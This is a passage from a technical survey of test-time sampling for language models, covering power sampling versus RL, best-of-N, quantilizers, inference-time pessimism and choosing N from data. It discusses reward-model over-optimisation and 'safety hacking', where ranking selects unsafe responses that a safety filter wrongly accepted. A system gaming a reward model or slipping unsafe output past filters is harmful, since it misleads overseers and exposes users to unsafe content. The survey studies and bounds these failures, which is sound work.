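3. Rewrite everything from that position to the end of the current block, again at temperature 1/4.
4. Accept or reject the new version with the Metropolis-Hastings rule, using the power distribution with α = 4 as the target.
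5. After ten proposed edits, move on to the next block, until the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

QAlign's edits come from the base model itself, so the probabilities of the endings cancel. Here the edits come from a low-temperature version of it, and a correction remains:

acceptance = min(1, C(new ending) / C(old ending))

C is a product with one factor for each position in the ending. Each factor is the sum of p(token | text so far)^α over every possible next token. It is close to 1 where one token has nearly all the probability and small where the probability is spread over many tokens, so the chain favours endings with concentrated next-token probabilities. In the two-token example, the factor for the second position is 1 after a and 0.5 after b. The chain therefore always accepts a move from ba to ab but accepts the reverse move only half the time, which corrects the low-temperature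 bias toward b.

Karan and Du compared the sampler with models trained by GRPO on the MATH training problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. The table gives the accuracy of a single final response, in percent.

| Base model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
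| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

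With the two Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on MATH500 and did better on HumanEval. Its responses were also more varied. When Karan and Du drew several responses per problem on MATH500, power sampling solved more problems than GRPO, whose pass@N levelled off.

Low temperature accounts for much of the improvement, though. On MATH500, it gave 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained, and power sampling added the other 5.8. The trained Phi model was also a weak baseline. GRPO improved its MATH500 score by only 0.6 points and made it worse at programming, so power sampling's 60-point lead on HumanEval mostly reflects unsuccessful training.

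Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling does for a response of the same length. They estimate that one pass of GRPO, with eight responses per prompt, generates roughly as many tokens as power sampling does for the same number of prompts.

### Harder problems and newer models

Two papers from October 2026 dispute the claim. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the same sampler on newer base models and on AIME problems, with up to 8,192 tokens per response. They trained their own comparison models with GRPO. All figures are single-response accuracy in percent.

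| Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.10 | 73.45 | 84.37 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 75.98 | 78.53 | 89.26 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.15 | 49.65 | 59.27 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.00 | 9.58 | 23.13 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 9.58 | 13.75 | 22.92 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.83 | 20.42 | 26.25 |

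Power sampling gained 2.35 to 3.50 points on MATH500. On AIME it improved only one of the four results, where it roughly matched greedy decoding's 13.33%. RL scored 6 to 14 points higher on all four.

Zhang and colleagues' gains on MATH500 look much smaller than Karan and Du's partly because the baselines differ. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, so their ordinary responses already had some of the benefit of low temperature. Karan and Du's gains on MATH500 were 3 to 8 points over their own low-temperature baseline.

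The sampler also handled long responses poorly. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. On MATH500, power sampling made Qwen3-4B-Base more reliable on problems it could already solve but did not help it solve additional ones. Over eight runs, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling, compared with 408 with ordinary sampling.

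Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of RL's advantage. They generated each response with the 4-billion-parameter base model, but used the RL model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems from four years, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%.

Part of the gain came from the first word. The RL model begins its responses with "Alright", and making the base model do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. With that opening, using the base model's most probable token at later points of disagreement gave 14.7%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on tokens that the base model did not rank first. Inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to less than half the base model's.

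These data still support the idea that RL mainly sharpens the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems at least once and the RL model 61.4%. But a user who wants one response would need a very good selector to benefit from the base model's 256 attempts.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ask whether the samplers produce the power distribution. In a 400-step test with large α, a Metropolis-Hastings chain behaved like a hill-climber, accepting almost only text with a higher probability and then staying where it was.

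The formula for the acceptance probability suggests that long texts cause this because small differences per token compound. Suppose the factors in C average 0.95 for one 200-token ending and 0.93 for another. The products then differ by a factor of 70, and the chain would accept a move to the lower-confidence ending only 1.4% of the time.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a faster alternative that extends many partial responses in parallel, copying those with high weight and dropping the rest. Talwar and colleagues ran a published version, Power-SMC, with 64 partial responses. Within 64 tokens, a few of them held so much of the weight that the population was equivalent to only about eight independent samples. By the end, all the responses came from six distinct beginnings.

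They then compared Power-SMC with simple ways of picking probable text. Best-of-16 draws 16 low-temperature responses and returns the one with the highest log-probability, either in total or on average per token. The version with pruning keeps the four most probable partial responses after every 64 tokens and copies them to get back to 16. Power-RLOO, their own method, trains the model to match the power distribution. The table shows accuracy in percent, with α = 4.

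| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-16, average | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
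| Best-of-16, total | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-16 with pruning | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | failed | failed | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

Talwar and colleagues conclude that simple best-of-N recovers most of the gain. On MATH500, their conclusion holds best for the version with pruning, which searches over partial responses. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, pruning recovered 6.9 of the 7.5 points that Power-SMC gained over low temperature, while ordinary best-of-16 recovered 4.1. On GPQA, pruning did worse than low temperature with all three models, and ordinary best-of-16 slightly beat Power-SMC. The table doesn't include Karan and Du's MCMC sampler, so the evidence against that method comes from the test of its chain.

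Power-RLOO had the best results with the instruction-tuned Qwen model, but with the Qwen base model it collapsed into extremely short responses. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the target. Every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so short responses tend to be more probable. For example, a 10-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token is 2.6 times as probable as a 200-token response with 0.99 per token, and 46 times as probable with α = 4. Samplers that miss the target avoid this collapse into short responses.

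Power-RLOO only approximates the power distribution, and we can't tell from its training loss how closely, because the loss includes the unknown normalising constant. Some of the collapse could therefore come from the training. Still, the preference for short text follows from the definition of the power distribution.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that accuracy doesn't depend on matching the target closely. Its version of the MCMC sampler skips blocks where the model is confident and concentrates edits near uncertain tokens. It omits a term that an exact acceptance rule would need, so it doesn't sample exactly from the power distribution even in the limit. It still had the best or joint-best accuracy in five of nine comparisons and ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the standard sampler.

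### How far the criticism applies to QAlign

QAlign uses a similar chain, but with β set so that it accepts about half of its proposals. A hill-climber accepts fewer proposals as it runs out of improvements, so a steady rate of 50% is evidence that the chain is not just hill-climbing. But the rate comes only from school mathematics problems, and the chain may behave differently on other tasks.

A high acceptance rate doesn't show that the chain has reached its target, because small changes near the end of the text can produce one. Faria and Smith acknowledge that rewriting only the ends limits how fast the chain explores. In a chain of 1,024 steps, only about 100 proposals start in the first tenth of the response. If the chain accepted one in twenty of those, it would adopt only about five new openings. A vote over 1,024 responses would then depend on a handful of approaches to the problem.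 Running several chains from different starting points and checking whether they agree would be a more informative test than the acceptance rate.

QAlign doesn't have the problem with short responses, because its target shifts the base model towards short text only if the reward model prefers it.

The results of Talwar and colleagues also raise the question of whether QAlign's gains come from sampling close to π or simply from favouring high-reward text. Comparing QAlign with the baseline suggested earlier, a vote among the winners of many small best-of-N groups, would help to answer it.

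### Selecting from a trained policy

A system can still sample many responses from a trained policy and choose among them. On the 120 AIME problems used by Zhang and colleagues, one response from the 4-billion-parameter RL model was correct 19.3% of the time. A majority vote over 16 responses was correct 16.7% of the time with the base model and 25.8% with the RL model. Even a perfect selector would have needed about four base-model responses to match the accuracy of one RL-model response.

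Drawing more responses adds less variety after RL. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 distinct openings on average and the RL model 3.2. This helps explain why the base model caught up in the share of problems solved at least once as more responses were drawn.

Voting also raised R1's accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam, from 79.8% to 86.7%. The gain was much larger for smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The version with 7 billion parameters went from 55.5% with one response to 83.3% with a majority vote over 64. For R1, 90.0% of the problems had at least one correct response among 64, so a perfect selector could have solved only about one more of the exam's 30 problems than the majority vote did.

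## When the reward model is wrong about complete responses

In the earlier example with four responses, best-of-N with a large N was almost certain to return the response that the reward model overrated. How far developers can safely raise N depends on how often this over-optimisation happens with real models and whether a system can prevent it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the standard reference for this pattern, which can arise both in reinforcement learning and in selection at test time. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, to choose among responses to GSM8K problems from several small language models. They found that accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, as it did for best-of-N in Faria and Smith's tests of QAlign.

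### A built-in limit on harm

Best-of-N has a simple safeguard. It can return a response only if at least one of the N draws produced it, and the probability of that is at most N times the probability for a single draw:

P(best-of-N returns y) ≤ N · p(y)

The same limit applies to the average harm per response, for any kind of harm. If one ordinary response in 10,000 reveals private data, at most 16 in 10,000 best-of-16 responses will, however wrong the reward model is.

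The worst case comes close to this limit. Suppose the reward model gives its highest scores to a group of bad responses with total probability ε. Best-of-N returns one of them whenever it draws one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 1/10,000, this probability is 0.16% for N = 16, 9.5% for N = 1,000 and 63% for N = 10,000. Keeping N small therefore protects against these responses, but the protection almost disappears when N is very large.

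The safeguard also limits risk only relative to the base model. If the base model often produces harmful responses, or if a single one would be disastrous, a limit of 16 times the base model's risk may not be enough.

### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor built a limit of this kind into a design for AI agents in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem using an agent that must make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Such an agent maximises a goal that leaves out much of what its operators care about.

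A quantilizer ranks the options by score and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, keeping their relative probabilities, instead of always taking the highest-scoring option. Restricting the distribution to this fraction multiplies the probability of each option in it by 1/q, so average harm is at most 1/q times what it is under the base distribution.

A quantilizer with q = 1/16 and best-of-16 have the same limit, since neither can make a response more than 16 times as likely as it is under the base model. The quantilizer makes every response in the top sixteenth 16 times as likely, whereas best-of-16 comes close to that only for the very highest-scoring responses. The reward model scores the quantilizer's output above a fresh response from the base model 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16. However, the quantilizer also has a larger KL divergence from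 the base model, 2.77 nats compared with at most 1.84 for best-of-16.

In the earlier example with four responses, one of them overrated, a quantilizer with q = 1/4 returns the best response 76% of the time and the overrated one 4% of the time. Best-of-4 also returns the overrated one 4% of the time, but it returns the best one only 55% of the time.

### A limit that no method can beat

Huang and colleagues ask how well any method could do with an imperfect reward model. They assume that each response has a true reward r\*, between 0 and some maximum R_max, which the system can't see. The system can only draw responses from the base model p, look up their probabilities, and score them with the reward model r̂. The reward model's error is its mean squared error on ordinary responses:

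ε² = average of (r̂(x, y) − r\*(x, y))² over responses drawn from p

They compare the system's output with that of a better policy π\*, called the comparator. The system's regret is the amount by which it falls short:

regret = average true reward under π\* − average true reward of the system's output

The regret depends on how far the comparator is from the base model, which Huang and colleagues measure with a coverage coefficient:

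C = average of π\*(y|x) / p(y|x) over responses drawn from π\*

A high coefficient means poor coverage. For example, if the comparator is the base model restricted to its best 1% of responses, each of those responses is 100 times as likely under the comparator as under the base model, so C = 100.

Huang and colleagues prove that for every method, and for any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a problem on which:

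regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

This limit exists because a reward model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about rare responses. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model is accurate except on 1% of the base model's responses, where it is off by 0.5. Its mean squared error, ε², is only 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. If the comparator produces only those responses, C is 100 and √(C · ε²) is 0.5, the full size of the error. The lower bound is a quarter of that, 0.125. Extra computation can't reduce it, because drawing more responses provides no information about their true quality.

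This worst-case result shows that no method can guarantee less regret from C and ε alone. Regret can still be much lower when the reward model's errors fall on unimportant responses.

### Why best-of-N can miss this limit

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that once N is somewhat larger than C, the regret is at most a constant times:

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

As N grows, the risk of not drawing a good enough response shrinks, but the risk of being misled by the reward model grows. As described above, best-of-N makes each response at most N times as likely as it is under the language model, so the reward model's mean squared error on the selected responses is at most N · ε². With ε = 0.05, the typical error on selected responses can reach 0.1 for N = 4 and 0.5 for N = 100.

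The best N balances the two risks. The resulting guarantee is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the lower bound for all methods is proportional to ε. If a better reward model reduced ε a thousandfold, the lower bound would also shrink a thousandfold, but best-of-N's guarantee would shrink only a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues also construct problems where no value of N does better than this. Like Faria and Smith, they object that N sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection.

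Best-of-N reaches the optimal rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if both the average and the largest value of π\*(y|x)/p(y|x) are small. When responses are either right or wrong and the comparator is the base model restricted to correct responses, the ratio is the same for every correct response, so its average and maximum are equal. When responses are graded by quality, the maximum can be exponentially larger than the average.

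### Pessimism at test time

Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate setting, β, to control how cautious the system is. The method replaces the usual KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which is half the average of (π(y|x)/p(y|x) − 1)² over responses from the base model. Because it squares the ratio, this penalty weighs heavily against making any rare response much more likely. The best policy under it is:

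π(y|x) = p(y|x) · max(0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β)

Here λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. To sample from this policy approximately, the system takes these steps:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) averages 1 over these responses.
3. Go through N responses in turn and accept each with probability (r̂ − λ)/(R_max − λ), or never if its score is below λ. Return the first one accepted.
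4. If none is accepted, return one more ordinary response.

The theory uses a fresh set of responses in step 3. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first set and used best-of-N if the system accepted nothing.

Suppose four responses score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the maximum is 1, and β = 0.2. The cut-off is then 0.4, because that gives weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3, which average 1. The system never accepts the two lowest responses, accepts the third with probability 1/3, and always accepts the fourth. With β = 0.05, the cut-off rises to 0.8 and the system can accept only the top response, while with β = 0.5 it falls below zero and the system can accept any of the four.

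The weights grow linearly with the score, so no response can become more than R_max/β + 1 times as likely as under the base model, which is 11 times when R_max = 1 and β = 0.1. The reward-weighted distribution, the target of QAlign, uses exponential weights, and with the same numbers it can make a rare response up to about 22,000 times as likely. The two values of β aren't directly comparable, since they multiply different penalties, but exponential weights can boost a rare overrated response much more. Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that the KL-regularised target can fail to reach the optimal guarantee for every choice of β, so keeping the target fixed is not enough by itself, because its shape also matters.

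With the right β, InferenceTimePessimism matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Its guarantee also doesn't weaken as N grows, a property Huang and colleagues call scaling-monotonic. Performance can still fall as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level. The right β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

### Results on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with four base models and four reward models. They generated about 20,000 responses per problem and repeatedly drew sets of up to 8,192 from them. The table shows the percent change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single ordinary response. The reward models are ordered from smallest to largest, left to right.

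| Base model | Method | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Pessimism | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| | Best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | Pessimism | +0.3 | +1.3 | +5.4 | +4.8 |
| | Best-of-8,192 | −3.1 | +1.2 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Pessimism | +4.2 | +25.4 | +57.3 | +53.2 |
| | Best-of-8,192 | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
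| Llama-3-3B | Pessimism | +5.2 | +14.4 | +27.5 | +29.7 |
| | Best-of-8,192 | −4.4 | +11.5 | +27.4 | +30.5 |

With OASST, best-of-N did worse than a single response for every base model. Pessimism avoided the loss, but the gains for the two Phi models are too small to distinguish from zero. With ARMO-RM, best-of-N did better than pessimism for all four base models, and by more than 10 points for Mistral-7B. On one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues found that ARMO-RM's highest score for a wrong response was below its highest score for a correct one. In that case, more draws can only help, and pessimism makes less use of the reward model's accuracy.

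The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues report its best β for each setting but fix N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They note that the two methods perform about equally when N is well chosen. Pessimism is therefore best seen as protection against an N that is too large. A better reward model helped far more than either method. Replacing OASST with ARMO-RM raised best-of-N's result from −12.1% to +63.7% for Mistral-7B.

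### Win rate instead of average reward

Sriraman and Block challenge the conclusion that best-of-N is suboptimal, partly revising earlier work that Adam Block co-wrote. They argue that average true reward is often the wrong measure, because nobody observes a numerical true reward for a chat reply or a story. People only say which of two responses they prefer. Sriraman and Block therefore measure a method by its win rate against the base model, judged by true quality instead of the reward model's scores, with ties again counting as half a win.

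They measure the reward model's error in the same way. Its pairwise error, ε_pw, is the probability that it disagrees with the true reward about which of two ordinary responses is better. A pair that is tied under only one of the two rewards counts as half a disagreement.

To describe how far the comparator is from the base model, they use the part of its probability that exceeds M times the base model's:

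E_M = average of max(0, π\*(y|x)/p(y|x) − M) over responses drawn from p

For a comparator restricted to the best tenth of the base model's responses, the ratio is 10 on that tenth and 0 elsewhere, so E_M is 0.5 for M = 5 and 0 for any M of 10 or more.

For every method that works with independent draws and their scores, Sriraman and Block prove that there are problems where the shortfall in win rate is at least a constant times the smallest value of:

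M · ε_pw + E_M

The minimum is over all M. A larger M lets the system follow a more ambitious comparator but exposes it to more of the reward model's mistakes. Best-of-N achieves this limit up to a logarithmic factor if N is roughly log(1/ε_pw) times the M that attains the minimum. In general, no method can do this with substantially fewer draws.

A large N still does harm by this measure, since best-of-N's bound contains N · ε_pw, which keeps growing. Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N responses and return one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, the system picks at random from the top 100. This is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although the paper arrives at it by a different route and doesn't cite Taylor. Its shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times:

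M · ε_pw + E_M + 1/N

The only part of the error bound that depends on N shrinks as N grows, so extra draws can't weaken the guarantee. The developer still has to choose M, and setting it too large exposes the system to the same mistakes as a large N does in ordinary best-of-N. For this reason, Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain dominant where developers don't need performance to hold up at any N. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown how much the variant helps in practice.

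The results also weaken if the opponent isn't the base model. Developers often measure win rate against a strong model such as GPT-4, and the bounds then grow by a factor L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for a response to the base model's. A much stronger opponent will often write text that the base model would almost never produce, which makes L so large that the guarantee is uninformative.

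### Why both results hold

The two papers agree that a large N can do harm. They disagree about whether a well-chosen N is good enough, and the answer depends on whether the *size* of a mistake counts.

Suppose a method's response earns 0.1 more reward than an ordinary response in 95% of cases and 5 less in the other 5%. Its win rate is 95%, but its average reward is 0.155 lower. The problems that Huang and colleagues use to prove best-of-N suboptimal depend on rare responses whose rewards are large enough to change the average. Sriraman and Block point out that such responses hardly affect the win rate, so those proofs don't carry over to win rate.

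The assumptions about the reward model also differ. Doubling every reward leaves the pairwise error at zero but can make the squared error arbitrarily large. A little noise in the rewards of almost equally good responses adds almost nothing to the squared error but can reverse many comparisons. A small error of one kind therefore doesn't imply a small error of the other, and Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error can't guarantee a good average reward. They also construct problems where InferenceTimePessimism has a far larger shortfall in win rate than their own variant, even with the best β. This is plausible because pessimism uses the numerical scores, while win rate depends only on their order.

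Sriraman and Block's assumptions seem the better fit for chat and creative writing, where preferences are the only evidence of quality and most failures are mild. Average reward is more appropriate when one bad response can do more harm than many slightly better ones do good, as with medical advice or an agent that can delete files. However, using average reward requires knowing how bad each failure is, and a reward model trained on comparisons is not guaranteed to measure that.

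The dispute doesn't arise for questions with a right or wrong answer. The win rate is then one half plus half the difference in accuracy between the method and the base model, so the method with the highest accuracy also has the highest win rate. Both papers conclude that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal for these questions. The GSM8K table contains only results of this kind, so we can't use them to decide which theory is better when quality is graded. Huang and colleagues suggest that judging whole proofs, and not only final answers, might show a larger advantage for pessimism.

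### Choosing N from data

Both papers leave developers to find a good N. They can't use the reward model's scores to find it, because the best score in a set never falls as the set grows. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) shows this on GSM8K, with 512 stored responses for each of 1,319 test problems. With a version of OASST as the reward model, the average score of the selected response kept increasing with N, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

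The N at which accuracy peaked depended on the base model. Compared with a single response, best-of-256 raised accuracy by 4.2 points for Gemma-2-2B but lowered it by 0.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.5 points for Qwen3.5-4B. For the Qwen model, the best N was 1, so any selection with this reward model lowered accuracy. A reward model can thus help a weak base model and harm a stronger one. With Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-256 raised accuracy for all three models, including by almost 24 points for Gemma.

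Finding the best N would be easy if a developer knew the true quality of every stored response. Schweisthal and colleagues assume only one response with a known true reward for each prompt, plus unlabelled responses from the same model. A service might have such data if each user rated the single reply they received.

Their method uses the labelled response's rank among the unlabelled ones. If the labelled response outscores a share u of the base model's responses, best-of-N makes it about N · uᴺ⁻¹ times as likely, so its reward gets that weight in the estimate for best-of-N. A response that outscores 90% of the others has a weight of 3.8 for N = 8 and practically zero for N = 256. One that outscores 99.5% has a weight of about 71 for N = 256. The developer needs only samples and scores for this, not the language model's probabilities for its text.

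A few labelled responses dominate the estimate when N is large. With 3,973 labelled problems, the estimate for N = 256 is about as precise as one based on 25 labelled problems. To reduce this noise, Schweisthal and colleagues add a model that predicts the reward of the response that best-of-N would pick. The labelled responses are then needed only to correct the errors in these predictions.

They offer two rules for choosing N. Value Maximization takes the N with the highest estimated accuracy. Safe Improvement calculates, for each N, a cautious lower estimate of the gain over a single response. It takes the N with the highest such estimate, or stays with a single response if no estimate is above zero. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B with the OASST reward model, where the best possible gain is zero. "Harmful choices" is the share of 100 repetitions in which the chosen N lowered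 accuracy.

| Rule | Average change in accuracy, points | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| Always N = 256 | −1.50 | 100% |
| Value Maximization | −0.82 | 73% |
| Safe Improvement | −0.19 | 14% |

Safe Improvement aims to limit harmful choices to about 5%, but this guarantee holds only with enough data. The 14% rate reflects imprecise estimates at large N. When Schweisthal and colleagues used only the weighted labels, without the reward predictions, harmful choices fell to 1%. That version was also more conservative. With the Skywork reward model, it improved Qwen by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.2 points for the version with predictions.

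Both rules choose a single N for all prompts, although the N at which selection starts to make responses worse can differ between prompts. The labels also have to come from prompts like those the system will receive later. A program can label mathematics responses by checking the answer, but people would have to label open-ended text. The method can also use pairwise preferences.

### Selection behind a safety filter

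Many systems use a safety model as well as a reward model. They draw N responses, discard those the safety model rejects, and return the remaining one with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, August 2026) studies what happens when the safety model accepts some unsafe responses. The paper uses the term safety hacking for cases where the returned response is unsafe but the safety model accepted it.

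This can happen even when selection doesn't target the filter. The filter lets through a few unsafe responses, and the reward model ranks them against the safe ones. If unsafe responses are more likely to get extremely high scores, a large N makes it almost certain that one of them is selected. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the filter and the reward model both have very small average errors. In their simplest example, the unsafe response has probability ε and always outscores the safe one, so about 3/ε draws are enough to select it 95% of the time.

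They also ran a simulation in which 39% of responses were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe but accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The reward model's scores were much noisier for the unsafe responses. As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 2.3% to 99.96%. Picking at random among the accepted responses kept that share near its original level, so the ranking caused the increase.

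The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three collections designed to provoke harmful responses and drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier from the HarmBench project to determine which were actually unsafe. That classifier also makes mistakes, so the figures are approximate.

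As N increased from 1 to 256, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with a reward model called Beaver, but fell to 6.8% with a larger Skywork model than the one in the GSM8K tests. The responses and the filter's decisions were identical, so the difference comes from how the reward models ranked the responses. For N = 256, the filter left only unsafe responses in 1.6% of cases with either reward model. An unsafe response outscored all the available safe ones in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

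These results suggest that developers should test the filter and the reward model together. They can't tell from a filter's error rate on ordinary responses how often the reward model will give the top score to a response the filter should have rejected. They can measure that directly by checking a sample of the returned responses at the N they intend to use.

Limiting the strength of selection helps here too. If a share κ of the accepted responses is unsafe, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of them returns an unsafe one with probability at most 10κ, however many responses the system draws. Wachi and colleagues prove a different bound, based on the coverage coefficient, for policies that stay close to the distribution of accepted responses, and apply it to a version of pessimistic sampling that uses only those responses. In their tests, this method's results were closer to those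 of random choice than best-of-N's were. This helped with Beaver but hurt with Skywork, where the method returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time for N = 256, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. No such method can remove the unsafe responses that the filter accepts, so its output can be safe only if the filter is good enough.

The theory covers only complete responses drawn independently. Wachi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that tree search and similar methods could amplify a filter's errors more, because these methods repeatedly steer the text towards high scores during generation.

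## When partial responses are scored wrongly

Best-of-N uses its reward model once per response, but search uses scores at every step, perhaps hundreds of times per response, so small errors can add up. Rohatgi and colleagues study this problem for the exact step-by-step rule, which samples from the reward-weighted distribution π by reweighting each possible next step according to its value. Two small examples show how the rule can fail when the values are only approximate.

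### A small bias that grows with length

In one example, the base model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, each equally likely at every position. A string without a c has weight 1 and any other string has weight 0, so under π all strings of a's and b's are equally likely. If k letters remain, the exact value of a partial string without a c is (2/3)ᵏ, because each new letter is a or b with probability 2/3.

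Suppose the scorer overrates every partial string that ends in *a* by 10%. The rule then picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. A string of 100 letters then has an average of 52.4 *a*'s instead of 50. Few people would notice, since the number of *a*'s typically varies by about 5 in either direction. In a string of 10,000 letters, the average is 5,238 instead of 5,000, and the typical variation is only 50.

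The excess grows in proportion to the length, but the typical variation grows only with the square root of the length, so the bias becomes more visible in proportion to that square root. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In this example, the distance is about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000, out of a maximum of 1.

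The rule still never produces a c, so the bias doesn't matter to a user who wants any valid string. It does harm when a system needs a representative set of responses, for example to take a vote or generate test data.

### A score that arrives one step late

In the other example, the base model writes 0s and 1s at random, and the reward is the share of 1s. Rohatgi and colleagues choose β so that each digit is 1 with probability 73% under π. The scorer gives each partial string the correct value for the string without its last digit. These scores are never wrong by more than a factor of 2, but both options for the next digit get the same score. The output is therefore the same as the base model's, with 1s only half of the time.

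Real process reward models could easily have such a delay, since a mistake in a proof may become recognisable only when a later line relies on it. The late score still shows whether the previous digit was a good choice, but a method that only moves forward can't use that information.

### A walk that can step back

VGB, the remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, can erase text as well as add it. It adapts a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling with approximate counts. Starting from an empty response, VGB repeats two steps:

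1. With probability one half, do nothing. The proof of convergence needs these pauses.
2. Otherwise, either erase the last step or add a new one, with probabilities in proportion to the weights below.

weight of erasing the last step = V̂(current text)

weight of adding a step = p(step | current text) · V̂(current text + step)

Here V̂ is the approximate value function. In the example with late scores, the walk writes 0s and 1s equally often but erases the bad digit, 0, more often. When it moves from a partial response ending in 0, it erases that digit 65% of the time, compared with 41% for one ending in 1.

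Stepping back cancels errors because moves between two texts have equal weight in both directions, once the weights of all moves from a text are scaled by the base model's probability of that text. If a text v adds one step to a text u, the move from u to v has scaled weight p(u) · p(step | u) · V̂(v) = p(v) · V̂(v), and the move back also has scaled weight p(v) · V̂(v). In the long run, the walk therefore makes each move as often as its reverse, and the time it spends at a text is proportional to the total scaled weight of the moves from there.

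The walk can leave a complete response y only by going back one step, so the time it spends there is proportional to p(y) · V̂(y). If V̂(y) is exact, this product is the weight of y under π. When the scorer overrates an unfinished text, the walk enters that text more often but also retreats from it more often. Errors in the partial scores therefore change how long the walk takes, but not how often it reaches one complete response relative to another.

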